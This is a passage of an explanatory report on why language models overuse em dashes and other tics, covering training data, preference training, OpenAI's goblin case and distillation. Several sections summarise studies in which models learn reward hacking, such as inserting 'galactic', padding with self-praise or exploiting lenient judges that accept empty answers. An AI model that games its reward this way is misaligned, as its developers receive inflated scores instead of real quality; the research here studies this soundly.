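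Models also differ in how they space the em dash. In Keleher's count, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put spaces around all 62 of its em dashes, while GPT-4.1 used no spaces around 52 of its 58 and o3 used none around any of its 96. If the models had all learned the em dash from the same text, they should also have learned the same spacing. The difference suggests that something specific to each developer, such as the example answers used in fine-tuning, shaped how its models write the dash.

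### Ordinary prose

A popular explanation is that the models copy the people who wrote their training text. Technically's *AI and the — em dash* (2026) calls this the simple explanation. The explanation's strength depends on how often people use em dashes, and published estimates of that vary, mostly by genre. In the table, the figures for novels come from 99% Invisible, and the two general figures for English come from a punctuation study that Goedecke cites.

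| Text | Dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Top Substack essays before ChatGPT | about 1 |
| OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to training data | 1.6 |
| English in recent decades | 2.5 to 2.75 |
| English at the historical peak, about 1860 | 3.5 |
| *Oliver Twist* | 4.5 |
| *Moby-Dick* | 7.8 |
| *Jane Eyre* | 11.1 |

The Substack figure is from Brewster (2026), who counted em dashes in 1,276 essays. The OpenWebText figure is from McGill OSS's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, a student's article, so it deserves some caution. GPT-4.1 used em dashes at about six and a half times the OpenWebText rate. Copying the average web page would not produce that rate. Goedecke also argues this, on the grounds that nobody would have noticed the dashes if AI text had only as many as human text.

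His argument needs a small qualification. McGill OSS points out that models learn mainly from essays and articles, while most people read and write short messages, where the dash is rare. A model that matched published prose exactly could still seem to overuse the dash. This may partly explain why people noticed GPT-4o's dashes, even though its rate is within the range of Freeburg's human essays. It can't explain the rates of GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which are well above the average even for published prose.

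In a variant of this account, models learned the habit from Medium, a blogging platform that automatically turns two hyphens into an em dash. Medium's chief executive believes this, according to a comment that Goedecke discusses. Goedecke replies that the conversion would change which character appears but not how many sentences are interrupted. That seems right, so the conversion might explain why a model prints an em dash where a person would type hyphens, but not why it interrupts its sentences so often.

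### Older books

Goedecke thinks scanned books are a more likely source. He argues that after ChatGPT's success, AI companies needed more high-quality text than the web and pirated e-books could supply, so they began to scan printed books. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024. It bought millions of books, cut off their bindings and digitized the pages. Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar, and that the scanned books were older on average than the pirated ones because people mostly pirate popular recent titles. Dashes were most common around 1860, so the new data would have contained more of them.

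The dates fit reasonably well, since GPT-3.5 came before the scanning and GPT-4o probably came after some of it had begun, but the effect is too small. Goedecke estimates that the older books use about 30% more dashes than modern prose, and he is trying to explain a tenfold rise. A model trained only on average prose from 1860 would use about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, a third of GPT-4.1's rate. GPT-4.1 uses them about as often as *Jane Eyre* does, and few books of any period use so many.

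Goedecke also says the books explain why the habit is so hard to remove by prompting. Freeburg's test suggests otherwise. Anthropic is known to have scanned books, yet its Opus 4.6 almost completely stopped using dashes when the prompt asked for flowing prose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept most of its dashes, though it is unclear whether OpenAI scanned books.

He acknowledges that he doesn't know when OpenAI began scanning books, and that the theory fails if it began before GPT-3.5. He is also puzzled that models would use nineteenth-century punctuation while their sentences sound contemporary. Counting em dashes in the output of Claude models trained before February 2024 would test the theory directly. If those models already used seven or eight per 1,000 words, the scanned books can't be the cause at Anthropic.

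### Markdown

Freeburg's own explanation starts from markdown, the formatting code described earlier. A row of dashes in markdown draws a dividing line and a single dash starts a list item, so a model trained on a lot of it learns to associate dashes with boundaries between units of meaning. When a prompt asks for prose, the model drops the headings and bullet points but keeps marking boundaries with em dashes, which are ordinary punctuation. Freeburg concedes that the em dash has no function in markdown, so the argument depends on a model treating all dashes as related.

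In the prose test, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 fit this account, losing their markdown but keeping 86% and 78% of their dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost its markdown and 98% of its dashes. Freeburg attributes this to Anthropic training its models to follow such instructions better. But under that explanation, a model that keeps its dashes supports the theory, while one that loses them doesn't count against it. The paper admits that the theory is hard to falsify for much the same reason.

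The prompt adds to the difficulty because it asked for "flowing" prose as well as no markdown. A dash interrupts a sentence, so a model could reasonably interpret "flowing" as a request for fewer dashes. A cleaner test would ban markdown without asking for "flowing" prose.

If a general tendency toward structure caused both habits, models that use more markdown should also use more dashes. Across the twelve models, the two rates have a correlation of about 0.57, which gives the theory some support. But Opus 4.6 wrote about nine dashes for every markdown feature, while GPT-4o Mini wrote more markdown features than dashes. The sample of twelve models from five companies is also small, and a company that reduces one kind of clutter will probably reduce the other as well.

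Freeburg also asked four models for essays of 5,000 words. GPT-4.1's rate rose to 14.03 per 1,000 words and Opus 4.6's to 12.91. Freeburg attributes the rise to longer texts needing more transitions, but a rate per 1,000 words already accounts for length. The essays covered only three topics, which may have suited the dash better, or each dash may have made the next one more likely.

### A mark that suits a writer who can't plan ahead

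Lamba includes that last possibility in *The Optionality Trap*, which compares a model to someone using a typewriter with no backspace key. After finishing the first clause, the writer must choose a punctuation mark before settling what the second clause will be. Readers expect an explanation after a colon and a parallel statement after a semicolon, but almost anything can follow a dash, including an aside, a correction or a fragment, so a dash is seldom wrong. A human editor can see how the sentence ends and would often choose a comma or a colon instead. Each dash also becomes part of the text the model must continue, which makes more dashes likely, so they come in clusters.

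Lamba says this account is untested and proposes a test. If the account is right, the gap between models' and human writers' em dash use should be larger where many continuations are possible than where the next words are nearly fixed. In other languages, models should similarly overuse whichever connector is most flexible. In Korean, for instance, comma patterns already help to identify AI text.

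A theoretical objection to this account is that writing one token at a time should not create an excess of dashes. If a base model has learned the correct probabilities, it will write a dash after any given opening as often as people did in its training text, whether or not it can foresee the end of the sentence. Its overall rate will therefore match the human rate. Settings that make a model favour its most likely next token could distort this, but they would mostly favour commas and full stops, which are far more common than dashes.

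The counts raise the same objection as they did for antithesis, because GPT-3.5, the Llama models and Claude Opus 5.5 write in the same way but use few or no em dashes. At most, then, Lamba has explained why the dash is convenient for training to reinforce. The account also fits poorly with o3, which reasons at length before it answers and still had the highest rate in Keleher's count. However, o3's reasoning may settle the content of the answer but not the wording of each sentence.

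A related idea is that the dash saves tokens. Lamba cites Maria Sukhareva, who found that sentences often get longer when the dash is taken out. Goedecke objects that a comma would usually be just as short, that almost any paraphrase makes a sentence longer, and that GPT-4o is too wordy for its training to have saved tokens on punctuation. Claude Opus 5.5 is weak evidence for the idea. Dashes in its Arena chat answers fell by 95% from the earlier version, while the average answer grew from about 453 to 481 words, according to Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente*. Anthropic probably changed many other things between the two versions, so the 6% increase in length may have nothing to do with dashes.

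### What Altman said

In July 2025 Altman appeared on *This Past Weekend*, the comedian Theo Von's podcast, where Von asked him why ChatGPT had "that hyphen thing". According to 99% Invisible's transcript of the clip, Altman said that a team at OpenAI works out what the model's personality should be. "A lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes", he said, and now there are too many. He called the result quite annoying and said that the company should fix it.

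Altman's explanation is the only one on record from someone in a position to know, and it fits the sharp rise between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But he gave it offhand on a comedy podcast, and 99% Invisible doubts that it is the whole story. Altman doesn't say how OpenAI learned what users liked, or what "added" means in practice. A team may have deliberately written more dashes into the example answers. Or users and raters may have preferred answers with dashes, and preference training then increased their use without anyone deciding to add them.

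The second reading needs only a slight preference. The formula from the earlier section on amplification gives the best possible model for a given reward, and it can be applied to a count of dashes. Suppose that the starting model writes λ dashes in an average answer, that they occur independently, and that each one adds δ to the answer's score. Training then multiplies the probability of an answer with *k* dashes by e^{kδ/β}:

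$$\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}\, e^{k\delta/\beta} \;\propto\; \frac{\left(\lambda e^{\delta/\beta}\right)^k}{k!}$$

This is the same kind of distribution with a new average, λe^{δ/β}. A tenfold rise requires δ/β = ln 10, or about 2.3. Raters would then choose the answer with one extra dash 53% of the time at β = 0.05 and 56% of the time at β = 0.1. The calculation assumes that the twentieth dash pleases raters as much as the first, which is surely wrong, so a real preference would have to be somewhat stronger for the first few dashes.

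No published experiment shows that raters preferred em dashes. Freeburg suggests that evaluators may reward the dash because it makes prose sound articulate, and Goedecke thinks they may have found it conversational. The raters' own dialect is an unlikely source, because Goedecke found only 0.22 dashes per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian English. Freeburg argues that taste is not the whole explanation, because semicolons also sound educated but persist less than dashes when a model is asked for plain prose. Freeburg's study did not count semicolons, so this is an impression. Researchers could test for the preference in the public data sets that Zamaraeva and colleagues used to study "rather than", by checking whether answers with em dashes win more often than their length would predict.

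Altman was talking about ChatGPT, so his explanation covers Claude and DeepSeek only if their users or raters shared the taste for em dashes, or if those models learned the habit from ChatGPT's output. Goedecke accepts that current models pick up some dashes from AI-written text, but he doubts that this explains the dashes in Chinese models, whose developers can train strong models on their own.

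### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI first gave users a way to turn the dash off, without changing the default. It announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the model as better at following instructions and easier to customize. Two days later, Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions, and called this a "small-but-happy win", according to Digital Trends. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI had only made the instruction work, and that the apology it had ChatGPT write for "ruining the em dash" contained an em dash.

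The default rate fell over the following year. By early 2026, GPT-5.4 wrote between 0.75 and 1.43 dashes per 1,000 words in Freeburg's two tests when it was not told to avoid them. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used them at about an eighth of the pre-ChatGPT human rate in Graphite's web articles. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released on 17 November 2026 and repeats OpenAI's promise of more natural prose, but gives no figure for dashes.

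### What removal suggests about the origin

How often a model uses the em dash by default is separate from how readily it stops when told to. With em dashes forbidden, GPT-4.1 still wrote a third as many as under the plain prompt, and half as many in the 5,000-word essays. Opus 4.6 started from a similar rate and stopped completely. A model's failure to stop is therefore a poor guide to where the habit came from. It probably reflects how well the developer trained the model to follow instructions about style, which would explain why OpenAI's fix arrived with a model that follows instructions better.

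The changes in the default rate are more informative. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have almost stopped using em dashes, yet nobody has reported that either company removed old books or markdown from its training text, which would be an odd thing to do. So post-training can override whatever the training text contributes. This doesn't prove that the habit started in post-training, because tuning can also remove habits a base model learned from its text, as it seems to have done with Llama, which uses few dashes.

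Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI should fix the problem. GPT-5 came out the next month and used em dashes at two to three times the human rate, and the first low count for a full-sized OpenAI model is from early 2026. If a team had put the dashes in through one deliberate change, it could presumably have reversed that change quickly. The delay fits better with a preference spread across the example answers, the preference pairs and the reward models, all of which OpenAI would have had to revise. OpenAI may also have had more urgent things to do.

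Measuring the dash rate of DeepSeek V3's base model could narrow down the explanations. Freeburg lists DeepSeek among the companies whose base models are not public, but DeepSeek has published this one, and the tuned version overuses the dash, at 7 or 8 per 1,000 words. If the base model writes about 0.5 per 1,000 words, as Llama's does, then nearly all of the tuned version's dashes came from post-training, through somebody's preferences or copied answers. If it writes 5, scanned books and markdown become much more plausible explanations, at least for DeepSeek.

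## OpenAI's goblins and other cases of training on a model's judgment

Altman explained the em dash in a few sentences on a podcast, but OpenAI has explained another habit at much greater length. In 2025 ChatGPT began to use goblins and similar creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces them to a reward the company used in training.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

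After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, and it doesn't say how common the words were before the launch.

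Mentions of goblins rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked for the source. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added instructions to their conversations. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality described a wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

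A playful prompt could produce such a difference without any effect of training. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during RL, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but that percentage requires at least 21. If each of 21 datasets were a coin flip, 16 or more would favor the creature answers about once in 75 tries, so the reward's preference is probably real. The size of the preference is unknown, though the amplification formula implies that even a small one could have been enough.

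Answers that mentioned goblins were probably also more playful, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general and reinforced the word "goblin" along with it.

OpenAI then tracked the words over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. It had applied the reward only with the prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The absolute increases must have been very different. For example, if mentions rose from 20 to 60 per 1,000 answers with the prompt and from 0.25 to 0.75 without it, both rates would have tripled. OpenAI concludes that the style transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's output. This fits how RL works, because each update changes the same weights that the model uses for every prompt. Some other part of training could also have raised both rates. OpenAI says the Nerdy reward stood out, which counts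 against this, but it gives no figures for the other rewards.

The model's own answers then went back into its training, which creates a loop:

```
1. A reward favours a playful style
                   ↓
2. Some high-scoring answers contain "goblin"
                   ↓
3. The model writes "goblin" more often   ←─────────┐
                   ↓                                │
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers          │
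   as examples for supervised fine-tuning           │
                   ↓                                │
5. The model becomes more likely to write "goblin" ─┘
```

Once the loop reaches step 4, the habit can persist without the reward because the examples contain it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

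OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

Copying alone might explain why the goblins returned. By the percentages above, the average ChatGPT answer contained about three times as many goblins as the average answer without the Nerdy personality. A model trained on a similar mixture, without the Nerdy instructions to distinguish Nerdy answers from the rest, would learn to use the higher rate in all its answers. But OpenAI doesn't say what mixture it used or whether it kept the Nerdy instructions. GPT-5.5's training may also have included the reward itself.

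As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in its Codex instructions not to mention goblins or any other "animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The public found the instruction before OpenAI explained it. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that it appeared twice in a file OpenAI had posted to GitHub earlier that week. OpenAI's post includes a command that removes the instruction, so outsiders could count the creature words with and without it.

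### Gaps in OpenAI's account

This is OpenAI's account of itself, and it gives percentages without the counts or data behind them. It is more believable than a boast because it describes a mistake, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether a person or a model produced the reward. RL generates too many answers for people to score each one, so a program almost certainly assigned the scores. It could have been a model judge following a description of the Nerdy personality, or a reward model fitted to human ratings. In the second case, the habit may have started with raters who found the goblins charming. The evidence that a reward spread the habit is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a machine invented it.

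No published test separates the effect of the reward from that of the copying either. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even if goblins disappeared completely from later models, that wouldn't show which had mattered more. The fall in mentions after mid-March doesn't show this, because retiring the personality removed the playful prompt. If the users who had chosen it then got ordinary answers, total mentions would drop by about two thirds without any change to the model.

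### Experiments that tracked a marker during training

A researcher who controls the whole training run can separate causes that OpenAI's inquiry could not. But few published experiments both train a model on scored writing and track a marker of style. The most informative are in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, a team based mostly at Sword Health, which works on AI counselling. They trained one model to write short stories and another to reply to counselling patients. *Writing-Zero* (2025) and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured broader features of creative writing.

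| Study and task | Scorer | Marker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldo and colleagues, short stories | Reward model fitted to human preferences between stories | The word "galactic" | In almost all stories by the end |
| Baldo and colleagues, counselling | Reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences | "Okay" at the start of a reply | From almost none to about 60% of replies |
| *Writing-Zero*, creative writing | Reward model giving a single score | Self-justification or praise added to the text | 22% of the average answer's length, against 4% and 10% in two models trained differently |
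| *Rubric Curriculum RL*, stories | Scores against a rubric | Repeated word sequences | Index up from 11.51 to 13.58 |

Baldo and colleagues started both runs from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had already been through post-training. For the counselling run, the model had also received further supervised fine-tuning. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The researchers then measured the markers on prompts they had kept out of training. The 971 story prompts covered many subjects, but "galactic" appeared in nearly every story.

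The reward models' scores kept rising throughout training, but quality on a separate test did not. On EQ-Bench, the story-writing test judged by a model, the model trained on the reward alone peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and finished at 54.8. This is the usual sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

To counter it, the researchers added penalties during a second run of each experiment. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, read a sample of answers with their scores and could describe one new bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller model then checked every answer for each habit on the list. The reward became

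$$r_t(x,y) = r_{RM}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where r_RM is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, h is 1 if the answer shows habit *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is 0.5, a fairly mild penalty under the Bradley–Terry rule.

Openings with "Okay" also spread in this second run, until a penalty covering them took effect. The two runs started from the same model and differed only in the penalties, which shows that the reward controlled the habit. The starting model almost never opened this way, so RL against the reward model must have caused the rise in the first run.

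Some of the penalties describe habits that readers know from other chatbots. Three of those for stories concern tidy endings:

- A sentimental epilogue continues long after the climax and restates the theme (added at step 50).
- An opponent abandons his position within one scene, moved by a short speech (step 95).
- A late revelation turns something the hero felt guilty about into a secret good deed (step 135).

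In the counselling run, GLM 5.2 added a penalty at step 152 for em dashes that set off an aside between nearly every clause. The dashes may have become more common because the existing penalties already covered other kinds of padding. These descriptions are weaker evidence than the counts of "galactic" and "Okay", because GLM 5.2 had instructions to find flaws in high-scoring answers and would tend to find some. It also judged the EQ-Bench scores, so the penalties may have helped partly by steering the stories towards writing it rates highly. Two other model judges confirmed that the quality of the counselling answers fell without the penalties and stayed higher with them. No other judges checked the stories, and no human readers rated the stories or the counselling answers.

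Correcting the reward model did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 used to train the counselling reward model. In each new pair, the chosen answer was clean and the rejected one showed a penalised habit. They then trained the counselling model again with the new reward model. Its quality still fell after an early rise, and it developed mostly different habits. Graphite's counts show that the tics of OpenAI's models also change between versions. This could happen if each version learns from a slightly different reward model and exploits different weaknesses in it.

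The reward models in these two experiments learned from people, so training may have exaggerated people's own tastes. For example, readers might slightly prefer space adventures. Or the reward model might give high scores to "galactic" for reasons unrelated to readers' tastes. Counting the word in the winning and losing stories that the reward model learned from would help to tell these possibilities apart, but Baldo and colleagues didn't do this.

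Each experiment also seems to rest on one training run per reward. A second run might have settled on another word.

### Length, repetition and garbled text

Researchers who use a model to score creative writing have mostly watched for general signs of failure. *Writing-Zero* compared a model trained against a single-score reward model with two others. The first model's answers were about 45% longer, and text explaining or praising the answer made up more than a fifth of the average answer. Reward models are known to give longer answers higher scores, which may be the cause. A user might see this habit when they ask for a poem and get one followed by a paragraph on its merits, though it isn't one of the tics that readers usually complain about.

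In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, plain rubric training made a 4B Qwen model repeat itself about 18% more than before. A method that combined a curriculum with scores based on comparing pairs of answers reduced repetition by about a third from the same starting level. So training on a model's judgment can increase or reduce repetition, depending on how the developer turns the judgment into a reward.

The rubric-trained model also put stray symbols and fragments of other languages into its stories. In one, a string of meaningless characters appears where the name of a reporter's newspaper should be. Baldo and colleagues saw the same thing in their story run, where GLM 5.2 added a penalty for garbled fragments at step 15. A careful reader would mark such a story down, so in both experiments the scorer either overlooked the fragments or didn't penalise them enough.

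RL with a judge need not narrow a model's choice of words. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) used a model judge to train small models on short pieces such as greetings. During training, entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, rose from about 0.7 to 1.6. However, the study did not track particular phrases, and stories can be similar even when their wording varies, as they were with Olmo 3's Think model.

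### Why one habit spreads and another doesn't

A scorer may favour many features, but training amplifies only some of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested which ones, using mathematics problems instead of prose. Model judges sometimes mark answers with no content as correct, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers put 14 such patterns into a small model's fine-tuning data at different rates, then ran RL with a judge's verdict as the only reward.

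They predicted that the first pattern to spread would be the one with the highest exposure, which they calculated before training:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{share of answers with the pattern} \times \text{share of these the judge accepts}$$

A pattern spread in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. In four smaller tests, the judge accepted the winning pattern less often than its rival (61% against 90% in one pair and 69% against 86% in the other). The pattern won because the model produced it about four or five times as often at the start. Nothing spread within 300 steps in the control runs, which had no added patterns.

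In three of those four smaller tests, the rival pattern had replaced the first winner by step 300, because the judge accepted the rival more often and the model still produced it occasionally. A habit can therefore be replaced even if the judge stays the same.

This is strong evidence of cause, because the researchers set the starting rates themselves and kept the judges fixed. If style works the same way, a tic spreads only if the judge scores it favourably and the starting model already uses it sometimes, as Shapira and colleagues' proof also implies. But marking a mathematical answer right or wrong differs from rating a story, and nobody has repeated the test with phrases.

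### Heilig's nonsense sentences

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, studied the scorer separately. GPT-5, released in August 2025, tended to write literary prose full of striking images that made little sense. Heilig argued that month that OpenAI had trained it to write what other language models rate highly, whether or not people would find the result coherent.

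The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes his later, larger tests. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from chosen categories, including the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked GPT models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10 and repeated the test many times. The models rated the extreme versions highly, even when they reasoned before answering. One had photons "whispering prayers" and a corpus that bled through a cryptographic hash. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed the models' rating of it, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

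The tests covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, so the preference for nonsense lasted at least seven months. Heilig thinks it could pass from one version to the next because companies increasingly use models to judge one another's work. His study had not been peer reviewed when AFP reported on it in March 2026.

His results show that these models are poor judges of literary prose, at least in very short texts. They don't show that OpenAI trained any model on such judgments. GPT-5 may have learned from its fine-tuning examples that dense metaphors belong in literature. That would lead it both to write them and to rate them highly, without either habit causing the other.

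Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told AFP that people may not be so different from the models. Readers also sometimes admire what they don't understand, but AFP's report mentions no group of people rating the same sentences. Shevlin still thought the weakness was a real danger where models work with little supervision, as when academic journals use them to review submissions.

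*What is Good?* (2026) had reasoning models rate texts from canonical literature to informal online writing, and found them much more sensitive to structure and voice than to vocabulary. This seems to contradict Heilig, whose results depend almost entirely on vocabulary. Both findings could be right, because his texts were only a few sentences long and left the models little structure to assess. *What is Good?* also found that the models' stated reasons didn't always match how they scored, so their explanations are a poor guide to what drives a rating.

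A later version of Heilig's test may also have been less reliable than the first. After he published the August results, GPT began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had noticed his results and changed the model. The phrases may also have entered the training data through online discussion, which would have had the same effect unintentionally.

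### Does training change a judge's taste?

Heilig worries about a loop in which a model learns to write for a judge, then becomes the judge for the next model. The loop would strengthen a habit only if training also made the model like that habit more when it rates other texts. Nik Khah (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two open families of 7B models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. He measured the base, supervised fine-tuned and DPO versions of each, both as writers of stories and as judges of story pairs.

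After training, the models wrote more predictable stories, but their judgments of stories hardly changed. As measured by a model from the other family, stories written after training were 7.0–9.2% less surprising per token than the base model's for OLMo 2 and 24–25% less surprising for Zephyr. When Nik Khah asked the models which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point.

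This counts against the simplest version of the loop, at least for small models and for predictability in general. A judge could still favour a particular phrase without favouring predictable stories overall. Training did make the judges worse in other ways. Story length and the order of the two stories swayed them more. When asked which text was more creative, they no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order. That failure resembles Heilig's, though these models are far smaller than GPT-5.

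### What developers say about model judges

It is unclear whether any of this applies to commercial models, because companies have published little about how they score writing in training. The Allen Institute's description of Olmo 3 is still the most open account. Baldo and colleagues cite technical reports from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and the Kimi team, as examples of training with rubrics that a model judge applies. They discuss rubrics as a method for open-ended tasks, which include creative writing, but don't say that either developer uses them for fiction.

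OpenAI's goblin post shows more about what happens after scoring: the company trained at least one model partly on answers its own models had written, whether people or a model had scored them.

### How strong each case is

The experiments by Baldo and colleagues are the best evidence on whether scoring can cause a tic. They compared training runs that differed in the reward, and they counted words, which doesn't depend on any judge's opinion. Their training was simpler than a company's, though, with a single task and a single reward. A commercial model learns from many tasks and rewards at once, some of which would push against a word like "galactic" in every story, so it would probably pick up such a habit more weakly.

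The goblins show the same process in a commercial product with many users. OpenAI could link the word to one reward and follow its spread to conversations where that reward had never applied. But it examined the training after the fact and then changed several things at once, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the habit would have appeared without the reward. The case is also unusually easy to investigate because "goblin" is rare in ordinary answers and one personality produced most of its uses, which would not be true of a device as common as antithesis.

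Heilig's tests are the weakest evidence about causes, because they involve no training. They do show that a widely used model can have strange taste as a judge. Baldo and colleagues' results suggest what could happen if a company used such a model to score fiction.

None of these cases explains a habit that models from different companies share. "Goblin" and "galactic" look like accidents of a particular reward, and another company's reward would presumably produce different ones. Reward training is a more plausible explanation for antithesis, since some public reward models give it higher scores, but no published study has trained a model with one of those reward models and counted the antitheses before and after.

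## Training on another model's output

A writing habit that arises by accident in one company's model can spread to other companies' models if they are trained on its answers. Those answers can reach a developer in three ways.

### How the answers travel

The most direct method is for a developer to send large numbers of prompts to a competitor's model and train on the replies. Most large companies forbid this in their terms of service but can't easily prevent it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), some foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

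A developer can also download a public training set that another company's model wrote. ChatGPT wrote the dialogues in UltraChat, and WildChat records users' conversations with OpenAI's models. UltraFeedback pairs answers from several models. More recent sets contain thinking traces generated by DeepSeek-R1 or Alibaba's QwQ. These sets preserve the style of the models that wrote them. UltraFeedback's answers date from 2023, so a model trained on them in 2026 could learn habits that newer versions of the original models have lost.

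Finally, a developer can reuse the output of its own earlier models, as OpenAI did with the answers about goblins. Anthropic says that large laboratories routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the output of their bigger ones. This can pass a habit between one company's models, but not to another company's.

### Style transfers more easily than ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) collected nearly 90,000 ChatGPT answers that people had already made public. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of these answers, then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompts. The last column gives the scores for a second ChatGPT answer, which is about as close as any imitation could get.

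| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations as equal to ChatGPT's answers or better. But on factual questions, the 13B model's accuracy fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The 13B model's accuracy rose to 27% when the researchers trained it on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers of the same kind as the test. A model trained on another's output can therefore get better at tasks its examples cover, but it picks up tone and layout from almost any examples. Part of the change in style occurred because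 the untuned models often failed to follow instructions at all.

Two small experiments by Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, bear more directly on why different companies' models sound alike. In the first, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat. A classifier could tell which of the two had written a text 96.5% of the time before the fine-tuning and 59.8% of the time after it, when guessing would give 50%. In the second, they tuned one copy of a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B, on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

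The source of the example answers therefore affected the style far more than the base model did. This is good evidence of causation, because the researchers chose the examples. It doesn't show which features converged, since a classifier can use any difference between texts.

Other experiments planted a known habit in a teacher model and looked for it in the student. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) used a watermark, a hidden preference for certain words in certain contexts that a statistical test can detect. It put the watermark into two models, had each write 40,000 texts, and trained Llama 3 8B on them. The test then detected the watermark in about 80% of the student's texts, compared with 1.4% or less for students of unmarked teachers. This shows that an arbitrary preference for certain words can pass from one company's model to another's, since the student had a different architecture and no one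 had designed the training to preserve the preference.

*Asking Back* (2026) planted a different habit, ending some answers with a question to the user. A hidden rule determined which prompts triggered the question. In one version, the teacher asked one in 17.85% of its answers, and the Gemma and Qwen students did so in 15.5% and 16.0% of theirs. These rates are consistent with the students learning how often to ask without learning the rule. A device that a teacher uses only where it fits could spread in the same way to answers where it doesn't, and readers would see it as a new tic.

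Training on another model's output can also make a model's behavior less varied. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) studied a 32B coding model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work. The student adopted all of Claude's types of action but chose among them less evenly, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower. This result covers only one pair of models and concerns code, though Olmo 3's Think model also lost most of its variety when it was trained on two other models' answers.

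Developers have some control over which habits a model picks up from another model's answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found numbered "Step" headings in all 200 of the Llama 3.3 70B answers it examined, and the phrase "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. It cites earlier work that suppressed such markers by carefully wording the prompt used to collect the answers. Rewriting the answers afterwards is less reliable for removing deeper traits. *Imprinting* (2026) trained student models on answers from versions of Qwen3 32B that differed in how strongly they avoided harm. The students differed in the same direction even when a third model had paraphrased all the answers.

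### Traits that pass through unrelated data

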